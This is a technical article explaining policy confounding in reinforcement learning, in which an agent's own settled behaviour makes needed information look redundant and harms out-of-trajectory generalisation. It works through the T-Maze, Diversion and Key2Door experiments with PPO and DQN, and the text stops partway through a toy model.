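# Policy confounding and out-of-trajectory generalisation in reinforcement learning

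## How an agent's behaviour shapes the data it learns from

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent produces most of its own training data, whereas a program that learns to recognise photographs usually starts from a fixed collection. The agent's behaviour therefore determines which situations the data contain. Once it has found one good way to do its task, it mostly encounters the situations that arise along it. Out-of-trajectory (OOT) generalisation is the ability to perform well on unfamiliar but possible paths through the environment in which the agent trained. Agents often lack this ability, and one explanation is policy confounding, in which an agent's own behaviour creates correlations that make information it needs look redundant. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) introduced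 both terms.

Their thought experiment involves an office robot that fetches coffee from a machine and makes copies in the printer room. On coffee errands it normally takes a direct corridor, though a longer route runs through the printer room. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy instead of coffee. On its usual errands, it had been in the printer room only when copies were ordered, so it had learned to act on the room and ignore the order. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) retells the story and calls the learned association a habit, which serves the robot well until something forces it off its usual path.

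### States, rewards and trajectories

At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the agent then receives a reward (a number) as the environment moves to a new state. The robot's state might include its position, the current order and what it is carrying. Its actions might include driving forward or picking up a sheet of paper, and it might earn a reward of 1 for delivering what the person ordered. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions given what it observes. The policy is usually written π, and π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run of the agent.

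The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In a small example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. This difference is enough to make the robot prefer the corridor. The value function V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

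The dependence of the data on the agent is visible in the formula for how likely a trajectory is. Leaving the rewards out, Murphy's version comes to

p(trajectory) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

The p terms are the environment's probabilities for where a run begins and what each action leads to, while the π terms are the agent's probabilities for choosing each action. If the policy gives zero probability to entering the printer room on a coffee order, every trajectory with that detour also has probability zero, so further practice under that policy will never produce one.

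### Having information and using it

Often an agent cannot observe the whole state, a condition called partial observability. Murphy gives the example of a camera image of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) point out that a single screen does not fully determine the situation in a game, so they treat the whole sequence of past screens and actions as the state. In practice, their program received the last four frames. If the office robot hears the order only once, at the desk, the printer room will look the same to its camera on a coffee errand as on a copying errand, and the robot can tell which errand it is on only from its history.

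Supplying the history does not guarantee that the agent will use it. A learned policy or value function's state representation is the part of the available information it uses, and a neural network can learn a representation that uses very little. Let x be 1 when the robot is in the printer room and 0 elsewhere, and let c be 1 for a copy order and 0 for a coffee order. On its usual errands the robot meets three combinations of x and c: elsewhere with a coffee order (0,0), elsewhere with a copy order (0,1), and in the printer room with a copy order (1,1). Suppose it has tried to pick up a sheet of paper in each of them, and only the attempt at (1,1) led to a reward. The correct rule is that picking up paper is worth x times c, but the simpler rule that it is worth x fits all three cases equally well. The two rules differ only at (1,0), in the printer room with a coffee order, which never occurs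 on the robot's errands. A network trained on these data can therefore reduce the weight on the order to zero without making any more errors.

A lookup table cannot do this, because it keeps a separate entry for every combination, so experience at (1,1) leaves the entry for (1,0) unchanged. The robot would not carry the copying habit over to coffee errands, but it would not have learned what to do there either, since that entry would still hold its initial value. Programs can merge the rows of a table to save space, but Suau and colleagues note that they normally do so before the agent starts learning its policy, when it has no habits that could distort the merging. Tables are infeasible for camera images or long histories, because the number of entries multiplies with each added variable. Most agents people want to build therefore use networks, which can drop inputs.

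### Data from the current policy and from earlier ones

How narrow the data become depends partly on the learning algorithm. An on-policy algorithm learns only from what the current policy does. The standard example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). In each round of PPO, several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. For each action taken, the algorithm estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action's expected return is than the average return expected from that situation. It makes several passes over this batch, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering that of the others, then collects a new batch with the updated policy. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its value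 when the batch was collected. In the best-scoring setting, the incentive disappears once the probability has changed by more than 20 per cent in the favoured direction. Successive batches therefore tend to come from similar policies. When all coffee errands run through the corridor, the next batch contains none through the printer room, and the earlier batches that did contain some are no longer used for training.

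An off-policy algorithm can also learn from the data of other or earlier policies. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues trains a network to estimate the Q-function. After action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s,a) towards r plus γ times the highest Q-value available in s′. This target does not depend on which action the agent took next, so any policy can have produced the experience. DQN can therefore store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it.

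Mnih and colleagues used the buffer partly because an agent's behaviour shapes its training data. If the best-looking action is to move left, they observe, most training samples will come from the left-hand side of the screen, and if the estimate then shifts to favour moving right, most will come from the right. They warn that such feedback loops can leave the network stuck in a poor solution. Sampling from the buffer protects against this by averaging over many earlier versions of the agent, but the protection is limited by the buffer's size. Theirs held the most recent million frames of a run of ten million, with each new experience replacing the oldest. Their agent also kept taking a random action one time in ten, which added some variety to the data. With a small buffer, no random actions and a policy that settled long ago, an off-policy learner may end up with data nearly as narrow as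 PPO's.

### Correlation without cause

The link between the printer room and copy orders is a spurious correlation. The two occur together in the robot's data, but being in the printer room does not cause anyone to want copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives the example of a barometer. When air pressure falls, the mercury drops and a storm soon follows, but the drop in mercury does not cause the storm. Air pressure is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate although neither causes the other.

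Suppose that pressure is low on 20 per cent of days, and that storms follow on 70 per cent of low-pressure days and 5 per cent of other days. The barometer reads low on 90 per cent of low-pressure days and 10 per cent of other days. A person who finds the barometer low should put the chance of a storm at 50 per cent. If the person instead forces the mercury down by hand, the reading gives no information about the air pressure, and the chance of a storm is 18 per cent, the average across all days.

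Causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, marks this difference with the do-operator. P(storm | low reading) is the 50 per cent that comes from looking, and P(storm | do(low reading)) is the 18 per cent that comes from intervening. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the barometer and the storm have the connection

reading ← pressure → storm

This is a backdoor path, a path between two variables that starts with an arrow pointing into the first. Intervening on the reading cuts that arrow, as *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) explains, and removes any dependence that ran along the path.

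One can sometimes work out the effect of an intervention without performing it. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) sets out the method, which is to find the probability of a storm given a low reading separately for low-pressure days and for other days, then weight each probability by how common those days are. With the numbers above, this gives the correct answer, 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18. But the calculation needs some days on which the barometer read low and the pressure was not low. With a perfect barometer there would be no such days, so one of the two probabilities would be missing. Similarly, the robot's usual errands never combine the printer room with a coffee order, so it cannot work out from them what the room means by itself.

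Suau and colleagues treat the policy itself as the confounder in the robot example. The robot's room matches its order because the policy sends it to the printer room for copy orders and keeps it out for coffee orders. Putting the robot in the printer room regardless of the order would be like pushing the mercury down by hand, and a blocked corridor has roughly the same effect.

Agents can also learn from logged data, which are trajectories recorded earlier by a person or another policy, whose behaviour then shapes the correlations in the data. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from an Atari game in which the demonstrator could see the opponent's position but the learner's data masked it. As a result, shots to the centre looked more effective than they were. More of the same logs would not fix this, because they would still omit the opponent's position,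 a hidden confounder that affected both the actions and their outcomes. The robot, by contrast, had the order but disregarded it, and a few coffee errands by way of the printer room would have supplied the experience it lacked.

### Visited, reachable and unreachable states

Whether a test reveals habits of this sort depends on where the agent is tested. The standard check in machine learning is to hold back part of the data and measure performance on it. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) argue in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this is misleading in reinforcement learning, because the agent's policy determined what went into the data. If a tenth of the robot's errands were held back, every visit to the printer room among them would still come with a copy order, so the faulty rule would get a perfect score.

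Witty and colleagues sort states into three groups by how an agent could come to be in them. The trained agent visits some states when it follows its own policy from the start. Others are reachable, in that some policy would lead there, but the trained agent's policy does not. The rest are valid states of the environment but unreachable, because no policy could encounter them in training. For the robot, the corridor with a coffee order is a visited state, and the printer room with a coffee order is reachable but unvisited. A storeroom whose door stayed locked throughout training would be unreachable, even though the robot could drive about in it. Witty and colleagues illustrate the division with a small grid where the agent must move one column to the right at every step. It can never get from its fixed starting square to the upper left corner, but an agent placed in that corner could still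 reach the goal.

Definitions of a reachable state differ slightly. Witty and colleagues require that some policy lead there with more than a small threshold probability, while Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, accept any probability above zero. Witty and colleagues call reachable states "off-policy" if the finished agent does not visit them, but the agent may have visited them during training. The robot may have gone through the printer room on early coffee errands before it settled on the corridor, and an outsider who tests the finished robot cannot tell. Unreachable states leave no such doubt, so Witty and colleagues regard them as the stricter test of whether an agent generalises at all. They remark that a lookup-table agent that had tried everything could do well in every reachable state, and most people would still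 not say that it generalises.

OOT generalisation concerns the reachable states that lie off the agent's usual trajectories. It is a special case of out-of-distribution generalisation, which covers any difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets later. Suau and colleagues use the robot to distinguish OOT generalisation from other cases. If the office floor is wet, the same motor commands move the robot differently. If someone asks for a glass of water, the robot faces a job it was never rewarded for. Failure in either case would be unsurprising, because training included neither wet floors nor requests for water. Failure when the robot goes through the printer room on a coffee order is different, because that route was always open, the office and the two jobs are unchanged, and making copies was never the right response to that order.

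Suau and colleagues concede that blocking a corridor changes the environment, but defend it as a way to put the robot on a route that was already possible. This defence holds as long as the obstacle only redirects the robot. If the camera also records a kind of barrier the robot has never seen, and the robot then fails, the unfamiliar image could have caused the failure as easily as the habit.

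## How a policy makes needed information look redundant

Suau and colleagues explain the problem with the Frozen T-Maze, a grid small enough to work through by hand. In the starting cell, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goal cells at the far end is correct. Reaching the correct goal gives a reward of +1, and reaching the other gives −1. Each step also gives a reward of −0.1, which favours short routes. The agent always observes its own location but sees the signal only in the starting cell. It can remember earlier observations, so it has enough information to choose the correct goal.

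An agent that wanders the maze must remember the signal until the end, because nothing else indicates where to go. Once it has settled on one shortest route for each signal, it responds to green by moving up at once and following the upper row to the green goal. It responds to purple by moving down and following the lower row to the purple goal. After the first move, being in the upper row means that the signal was green, so the agent can forget the signal and steer by location without changing its return.

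The habit fails in the test version of the maze, where a patch of ice halfway along moves the agent from the upper row to the lower, or the other way round. After a slip to the lower row, an agent that remembers a green signal can cross back, but one that goes by location continues to the purple goal and gets −1. Agents that Suau and colleagues trained with PPO earned clearly less with the ice than without it. The agent could have changed rows in the original maze by moving two steps up or down, so the ice takes it to states that were already reachable.

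The agent's location can replace the signal only if the two routes share no cells. The agent could also take equally short routes that do share cells, by first moving part of the way along a middle row and turning up or down later. In the shared cells, its location would be the same after either signal, so it would have to remember the signal until it turned. Both ways of crossing the maze earn the same return, so whether the signal becomes redundant depends on which of several equally good policies the agent learns.

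### The signal is the common cause

There are four combinations of signal and goal. Green with the green goal and purple with the purple goal pay +1, and the two mismatches pay −1. Once the agent has settled, its runs contain only the matches, so every arrival at the green goal comes with a reward of +1. Part of this correlation is spurious, because the green goal pays +1 only after a green signal. The spurious part runs along this path:

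location ← first action ← signal → reward

The agent is in the upper row because its first action was to move up, and it moved up because the signal was green. The signal also affects the reward, since it determines which goal is correct. (The diagram of Suau and colleagues has a separate hidden variable for the correct goal, but the signal always reports it accurately, so one can treat the two as one variable.)

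This backdoor path has the same form as the one between the barometer and the storm, and the signal is an ordinary common cause. As with a perfect barometer, one cannot tell from the data that the link is only a correlation, because the settled agent's green runs all end at the green goal.

Air pressure moves the mercury in a barometer whatever anyone decides, but in the maze the signal affects the agent's location only because the agent's policy is to go up on green and down on purple. If the agent chose its first action by tossing a coin, the arrow from signal to action would disappear, and the agent's location would carry no information about the signal.

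Suau and colleagues call the policy itself the confounder and draw it as a separate node with arrows to present and future observations. This is hard to take literally for data from a single settled policy, because the policy is then the same in every run, and something that never varies cannot correlate with anything. The signal is more accurately described as the common cause, with the policy linking it to location. The policy does vary in data that mix several policies, such as a large replay buffer, but Suau and colleagues expect the least trouble with such data.

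An agent's own past actions can serve as the signal. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) describes a task with two moves, each up or down. The first move is arbitrary, and the best second move is to repeat it. The agent that collects the data chooses its first move by coin toss and then always repeats it, so every run earns a reward of 1. If a value function is trained on these runs without the first move, because the program uses short segments of long histories to save computation, both second moves appear to be worth 1. Yet an agent that could not remember its first move would match it only half the time. The missing first move is a common cause of the second move and the reward, and the policy again links the two moves.

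Pan and Schölkopf also looked for this effect in Atari games. They shortened the learner's context to make the effect easier to see, and compared agents that chose actions from the full history with agents that used only as many recent frames as that context held. This difference shifted the overall score by about 10 per cent. In these experiments the program removes the information before learning starts, whereas the T-Maze agent has the signal available and stops using it.

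### What it costs to ignore the signal

Agents rarely follow their usual routes perfectly. Suppose the agent takes the wrong branch with probability ε and afterwards steers by location alone. Leaving step costs aside, its average reward is

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (−1) = 1 − 2ε

An agent that remembers the signal can correct the mistake by crossing to the other row, so it earns 1 every time. With ε = 0.01, remembering the signal raises the average reward per run by 0.02, from 0.98 to 1. If something outside the agent's control picks the branch at random, the agent that goes by location reaches the correct goal half the time and earns 0 on average, while the one that remembers still earns 1. The gain from remembering is then 1 per run, fifty times as much as in training.

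Step costs slightly further reduce the incentive to remember during training. A wrong first move followed by a crossing makes the route two steps longer, so the correction gains 1.8 instead of 2, and remembering is worth 0.018 per run at ε = 0.01. In the first version of their paper, Suau and colleagues wrote that an agent may drop redundant variables if keeping them takes extra "effort". They did not define effort, though they mention limited memory, computing power and data as reasons simple habits can be an advantage. At ε = 0.01, an effort worth more than 0.018 per run would make forgetting the better choice, and at ε = 0 any effort would.

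A similar imbalance arises when a network learns to predict rewards. If its only input is that the agent has reached the green goal, its best prediction is 0.98, with a mean squared error of about 0.04 in training. With a random branch, the same prediction has a mean squared error of about 1.96. Using the signal would reduce the training error only slightly, even though it would remove nearly all of the off-path error.

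### Sufficient everywhere or only on the usual path

To define redundancy precisely, Suau and colleagues describe each state by a set of variables. In the T-Maze, a single observation does not contain everything the agent needs, so they take the whole history as the state. After the eight moves of a usual run, the history has 26 variables: nine locations, nine signal readings (all blank except the first) and eight actions. A state representation, written Φ, keeps some of these variables and drops the rest. States that agree on all the variables Φ keeps look the same to the agent and form an equivalence class. For example, if Φ keeps only the current location, all histories that end at the green goal belong to the same class, whether the signal was green or purple.

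A representation is Markov if it meets two conditions for every state and every action:

- **Rewards:** the action earns the same reward in all states of a class.
- **Transitions:** the action leads to each possible next value of Φ with the same probability from all states of a class.

The reward condition requires the representation to include the signal at the goal, and the transition condition requires it to keep the signal on the way there. Halfway through the maze, the signal affects neither the next reward nor the next location. But if the representation dropped the signal there and included it again at the goal, it could not predict its own next value. Any policy has the same expected return whether it is calculated from a Markov representation or from the full state. Earlier work on simplifying decision problems calls this property bisimulation.

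A Markov representation is minimal if removing any of its variables would make it no longer Markov. A representation is π-Markov or π-minimal if it meets the corresponding definition when we consider only the states that a policy π visits and the actions it takes there.

| Representation | Where it must predict correctly | May it keep spare variables? | Example in the T-Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | Every state and action | Yes | Initial signal, location, current signal reading |
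| Minimal | Every state and action | No | Initial signal, location |
| π-Markov | States π visits, actions π takes there | Yes | Initial signal, location |
| π-minimal | States π visits, actions π takes there | No | Location alone, after the first move |

In the starting cell, the agent still needs the signal to choose its first move. The definitions allow this because a representation can keep different variables in different states.

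Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) draw a similar contrast in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, although their aim is to make learning faster. They think full bisimulation can be too strong, because it makes the representation account for policies that the agent may never choose. Bisimulation for a single policy can be too weak, because the representation has to change whenever the policy does, which happens throughout learning.

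### Why fewer variables can be enough

Suau and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that, for any policy π and any minimal representation, there is a π-Markov representation that needs no more variables than the minimal one in the states π visits. In some cases, there is one that needs fewer.

The first half holds because π visits a subset of all states, and a representation that predicts correctly in every state also predicts correctly in that subset. The proof uses a lemma about two policies. If the second policy takes only actions that the first can take, it can reach only states that the first can reach, so variables that suffice under the first policy also suffice under the second.

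To make a needed variable look redundant, a policy must give probability zero to an action that is the only way into some state. The representation then no longer has to account for that state, and it can drop a variable that mattered only there. Suau and colleagues use the T-Maze as an example to prove that this sometimes happens. The settled policy never goes up after a purple signal, so the agent is never in the upper row then, and the representation needs only the agent's location in the states that remain.

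The formal result requires a probability of exactly zero, but neural networks that output action probabilities usually give every action a nonzero probability. With any ε above zero, the agent will occasionally reach the green goal after a purple signal, so location alone is no longer π-Markov. The formal result therefore describes a limit that policies approach as they settle. Near that limit, the ε calculation is more useful because it shows how little the learner loses by treating the signal as redundant.

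Proposition 1 also establishes only that a smaller representation exists, which leaves open whether a learning algorithm will find it. Even the existence result could seem unimportant, and Suau (2024), in the thesis *Leveraging Factored State Representations for Enhanced Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledges that its truth "may appear incidental". Perhaps only bad policies avoid so many states that needed information becomes redundant. The T-Maze rules this out, since its settled policy is optimal. Suau and colleagues go further and argue that optimal policies in particular tend to visit states full of redundant information, above all where past actions strongly influence future states. They support this with examples and do not prove it, so it remains an empirical question how common the effect is. (A policy can also make a variable useful that is irrelevant in general, such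 as a clock.)

### The definition of policy confounding and Theorem 1

In the formal definition, a policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the corresponding probabilities for the next value of Φ differ. The left-hand side is the reward in those states of the class that π visits. On the right-hand side, do(Φ(s)) fixes the variables that Φ keeps and takes in every state of the class, whether or not π visits it. If Φ keeps only the location and the agent is at the green goal, the left-hand side is +1. Suau and colleagues write the right-hand side as ±1, because the signal could have been either colour.

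Theorem 1 connects this definition to the counting of variables. If a π-Markov representation makes do with only some of the variables of a minimal representation, then π confounds it. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that Φ is π-Markov and keeps only some of the minimal variables, but π does not confound it.
2. Then the two sides of the definition are equal for every state and action, both for rewards and for transitions.
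3. The right-hand side covers all states of a class. The reward must therefore be the same throughout the class, including in states that π never visits. This is the reward condition for a Markov representation.
4. By the same argument, the transition probabilities must be the same throughout the class, which is the transition condition.
5. Φ is therefore Markov. But a minimal representation stops being Markov when it loses a variable, so Φ cannot be Markov, and the supposition in step 1 is false.

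In the T-Maze, the green goal gives a reward of +1 after a green signal but −1 after a purple one. If the policy did not confound location, the reward would have to be +1 after both signals.

### How much of this is confounding?

The proof depends mainly on step 3, which replaces "unconfounded" with "Markov". In *Breaking Habits*, Suau states that, strictly speaking, only a Markov representation satisfies the conditions. But if the two words mean the same thing, the theorem reduces to the claim that a representation with too few variables to be Markov is not Markov, which follows from the definition of a minimal representation. The proof does not use a common cause, a backdoor path or anything else about how the policy produced the correlation.

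This comes from an unusual reading of the do-operator. *Causality, mediation and time* sets out the standard reading, under which fixing the agent's location would break its link to the signal but leave green and purple signals as common as before. If the two signals are equally common, putting the agent at the green goal gives an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If nine signals in ten were green, the average would be 0.8. Suau and colleagues would give ±1 in both cases, because they list the possible rewards without their frequencies.

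On either reading, the policy in the T-Maze confounds location, since +1 differs from both 0 and ±1. In other cases the readings can disagree, and location can be unconfounded without being Markov. Suppose the agent picks its branch by tossing a coin and then stays in that row. Its location is then independent of the signal, so the average reward at the green goal is 0 whether the agent is observed there or placed there. Location is therefore unconfounded in the standard sense, but it is not Markov on its own, because the reward may be +1 or −1.

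The definition by Suau and colleagues does not clearly settle this case, because its left-hand side is the reward at any visited state in the class, which assumes that all of those states give the same reward. Suau's thesis instead writes the left-hand side as the set of rewards in the visited states. Both sides are then {+1, −1}, so the policy does not confound location. An unconfounded representation is therefore guaranteed to be Markov if it is π-Markov, as in Theorem 1, but not in general.

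A policy of staying put, which Suau and colleagues use as their first illustration of Proposition 1, raises a more basic doubt. An agent that never leaves the starting cell receives the same reward at every step, so its π-minimal representation is empty. Because the empty set is smaller than the set of signal and location, Theorem 1 classifies this as policy confounding.

There seems to be no spurious correlation here. The agent's location and reward never change, and an empty representation contains no variable that could correlate with anything. On the standard reading of the do-operator, setting no variables is not an intervention, so the two sides of the definition are equal. The agent knows nothing about the goals because it has never visited them, not because its experience is misleading.

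Allen and colleagues describe a similar collapse without mentioning confounding. A representation trained only to predict its own next value can end up mapping every state to zero, because its predictions are then always correct. Training it to predict rewards as well normally prevents this, since a representation that is always zero cannot predict rewards that vary. But if the agent stays put, its reward never varies, so predicting rewards does not prevent the collapse.

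Suau and colleagues clearly regard the T-Maze as the more interesting case, but they use the same name for both cases in their theorem. An agent can therefore satisfy the definition without having learned from a spurious correlation. To show that a correlation misled an agent, one needs to know that the agent ignores a variable it needs, that the variable changed during training, and that something else in the data changed with it.

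### Diversion, where the agent sees everything

The T-Maze requires memory, but policy confounding can also occur without it. In Diversion, a second maze built by Suau and colleagues, the agent observes its exact position at every step as eight binary digits, seven for the column and one for the row. The best route from start to goal runs along the top row, so the row digit never changes on that route, and the agent can ignore it and track its progress from the column alone. In the test version, a diversion sign halfway along forces the agent into the bottom row, where it needs the digit it has learned to ignore.

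An agent that ignores a variable can turn a fully observed problem into a partially observed one. Allen and colleagues show this with a deterministic four-state problem in which they merge two states into one. When the agent acts at random, one action in the merged state appears to lead to a particular next state half the time, but that outcome can be certain given the previous state and action. If the agent stays in the merged state for many steps, it has to remember how it got there, however long ago that was. The Diversion agent has a similar problem once it ignores its row, because it can no longer tell two different cells apart.

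Full observability thus does not prevent the problem. But Diversion has a different causal structure from the T-Maze. On the usual path the row never varies, so it cannot be a common cause of the column and the reward. The column predicts the reward as long as the agent is in the top row, and the agent goes wrong by applying the same rule in the bottom row. In this respect Diversion is closer to the policy of staying put. In the T-Maze, the signal varies from run to run, and the settled agent's data contain two variables, signal and location, that predict the reward equally well.

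This difference affects what a better representation could achieve. A T-Maze agent that kept relying on the signal could have learned a rule that also works in the wrong row, such as heading for the goal of the matching colour. In Diversion, a network trained only on the usual path cannot learn what the row digit means, because the digit never changes. Keeping the digit in the representation would make the correct behaviour possible, but the agent would still need some experience of the bottom row to learn it. Experience of the wrong branch would also help the T-Maze agent, so one remedy may work for both mazes even though only the T-Maze involves a common cause.

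## When the shortcut forms during training

A settled agent can ignore the signal without loss, but it won't necessarily do so. To test whether agents do, Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents in three small mazes. Throughout training, they tested the agents in the original maze and in a version that forces them off their usual route, using the ice in the Frozen T-Maze and the sign in Diversion.

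The third maze, Key2Door, is a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent needs the key to open the door, and because it cannot see whether it is carrying the key, it has to remember picking it up. Every training episode starts at the key's end. Once the agent's policy has settled, it always has the key by the time it nears the door, so it can rely on its location instead of remembering the pickup. In the test version, the agent starts close to the door without the key and should walk back to fetch it.

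The agents were small neural networks with two layers of 128 units. In the mazes that require memory, their input was a stack of recent observations. Suau and colleagues averaged each result over ten training runs with different random seeds.

### PPO's test return rises and then falls

In all three mazes, PPO's return in the test version at first rose along with its return in the original, then fell once the agent had settled on one route. DQN did as well as possible in both versions, and still did so long after its policy had converged. Its test return was slightly lower only because the test routes are longer and each step carries a penalty of 0.1.

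The early rise helps rule out a simpler explanation, that the test versions were too unfamiliar. That explanation is plausible for Key2Door because no training run begins beside the door. The agent could have stood in that cell without the key during training, but it could never have had the history with which it starts the test. However, PPO agents did better from the same start earlier in training, and DQN agents handled it throughout.

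Suau and colleagues attribute the difference between the algorithms to the data each trained on. Each PPO batch came from 128 steps per copy of the agent, or about sixteen eight-move runs of the T-Maze. PPO trained on each batch three times, then discarded it. DQN trained on data from a mixture of old and new policies. But PPO also adjusts action probabilities directly, while DQN estimates values, so this comparison alone cannot show that the data made the difference.

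### A smaller buffer makes DQN fail too

A second experiment varied only the size of the replay buffer. All agents used DQN and began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions, ε, fell steadily to zero over the first 20,000 steps. One group had a buffer of 100,000 experiences and the other kept only the latest 10,000. With the small buffer, DQN's test return in the T-Maze also fell after the exploration phase. Buffer size affected test results in the other two mazes as well.

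The two groups trained on very different data. Exploration took up a fifth of training, which implies runs of 100,000 steps, so the large buffer never discarded anything. At the end of a run, a fifth of its contents still came from the exploration phase, and about 10,000 of its 100,000 actions were random. About 51 of the 256 experiences DQN drew for each update would then have come from that phase. The small buffer had lost all its exploration data by step 30,000. With one update every five steps, the agent then made about 14,000 updates on data that contained no random actions.

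A larger buffer holds more experience and keeps data from older policies. In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) varied buffer size and data age separately on 14 Atari games, using Rainbow, an extension of DQN. In the standard setting, the buffer holds a million experiences and its oldest data come from a policy 250,000 updates old. Reducing that age to 25,000 updates raised the median score by 17 per cent, and increasing it to 2.5 million lowered the score by 57 per cent. Part of the gain may come from extra experience, because the agent must play more per update to keep a buffer of the same size fresher. With a still larger buffer, very recent data hurt performance in two games where rewards are rare, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*.

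These scores come from the agents' ordinary play, and Fedus and colleagues did not push agents off their usual paths. Someone who chose a buffer by such scores would often favour recent data and see little reason to give plain DQN a larger buffer, since making the buffer ten times the standard size changed its score by only 0.1 per cent. In the mazes, however, the older data determined whether DQN could cope with a detour.

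### Why noise did not help in Key2Door

Fresh random actions can substitute for old exploration data. When Suau and colleagues let ε fall only to 0.1, DQN agents with the small buffer continued to do well on the ice. Their buffer would have held about 1,000 random actions at any time. PPO has no setting that fixes the share of random actions, so Suau and colleagues had the environment override the agent's choice with a random action 20 per cent of the time. PPO's test return in the T-Maze then no longer fell. With eight moves in a run, about 83 per cent of runs would contain at least one override (1 − 0.8⁸), although some overrides would match the agent's own choice.

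| Training | Frozen T-Maze | Key2Door | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fails off the usual route | Fails | Fails |
| DQN, large buffer | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| DQN, small buffer, ε = 0.1 | Succeeds | Fails | Improves |
| PPO, 20% random override | Succeeds | Fails | Improves |

The mazes differ in how many wrong moves the agent must make to get the experience it lacks. In Diversion, one wrong move takes the agent into the bottom row. In the T-Maze, one wrong move can take it into the middle row, where its location does not reveal the signal. In Key2Door, the agent has to walk the length of the corridor without the key.

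A later version of Key2Door by Suau makes it possible to estimate how rarely this happens. The agent starts at location 2 in a corridor numbered from 0 to 6, with the key at the low end, and can only move left or right. To reach location 6 without the key, it must move the wrong way at least four times. If a random action replaced the agent's choice 20 per cent of the time, the agent would still take the best action about 90 per cent of the time, because half of the random actions would be correct. The chance of four wrong moves in a row is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

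Suau simulated how often an agent at location 6 would lack the key. The figure is 16.8 per cent for an agent that moves at random, 1.8 per cent for one that takes the best action 70 per cent of the time, and less than 0.1 per cent for one that does so 90 per cent of the time. This probably also explains why the large buffer worked in Key2Door when noise did not. The buffer still held the early, almost random runs, in which agents often reached the door without the key. More noise would produce such runs later in training too, but Suau and colleagues warn that too much noise can change which policy is best.

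### Switching the signal in the agent's memory

A fall in test return does not show what the agent is ignoring. Suau and colleagues therefore took the stack of observations a PPO agent would have at each cell of the T-Maze and changed only the signal, from green to purple. They gave both versions to the policy network and compared the resulting action probabilities. If the agent relies only on location, the two sets of probabilities should be the same.

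They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(a) is the probability of action a with the original signal and Q(a) its probability with the switched one, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × log(P(a)/Q(a))

where the sum runs over all actions. The result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose there are two actions, and the agent chooses them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If switching the signal reverses these probabilities, the divergence is 1.76 (using natural logarithms). If it only shifts them to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is 0.01.

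Before training, the switch had almost no effect, with divergences on the order of one in a million. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the top right of the maze, near the green goal. That effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the effect in the starting cell kept growing. The agent had first learned to use the signal near the goal, but ended up using it only at the start.

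The agent's memory stack held ten observations and a usual run contains only nine, so the network was still receiving the signal when it stopped responding to it.

Suau later repeated the test after 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 steps. Agents that learned from raw Q-values instead of advantages again ended up largely ignoring the signal after the starting cell. Their routes became more fixed over the same period, which fits the idea that agents learn to ignore the signal as they settle on a path.

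### Why training makes the agent ignore the signal

The theory of policy confounding does not explain why training makes the agent ignore the signal. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in whatever direction improves the training objective. If an agent earns the same return whether it uses the signal or ignores it, switching from one to the other does not improve the objective, so an agent that used the signal after 10,000 steps could have gone on using it.

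One possible reason is that using the signal takes "effort", the word used in the first version of the paper. But the training settings that Suau and colleagues list include no penalty for using an extra input, and two layers of 128 units should have ample capacity for a signal with two values. Neither a penalty nor limited capacity therefore seems a likely explanation in these mazes.

Suau and colleagues also suggest that the agent may "forget" that the signal mattered under its earlier policies. They see no reason for an agent to pick up the shortcut while its policy is still changing, but expect problems once it trains repeatedly on the same trajectories. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as the loss of earlier knowledge when a network learns something new. Researchers have mostly studied it in networks that learn one task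 after another, but *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent's data can also shift while it is learning a single task.

A toy model with two weights shows how this could happen in the T-Maze. Let z be the agent's preference, in the upper row near the end, for continuing to the green goal over turning back:

z = b + w × s

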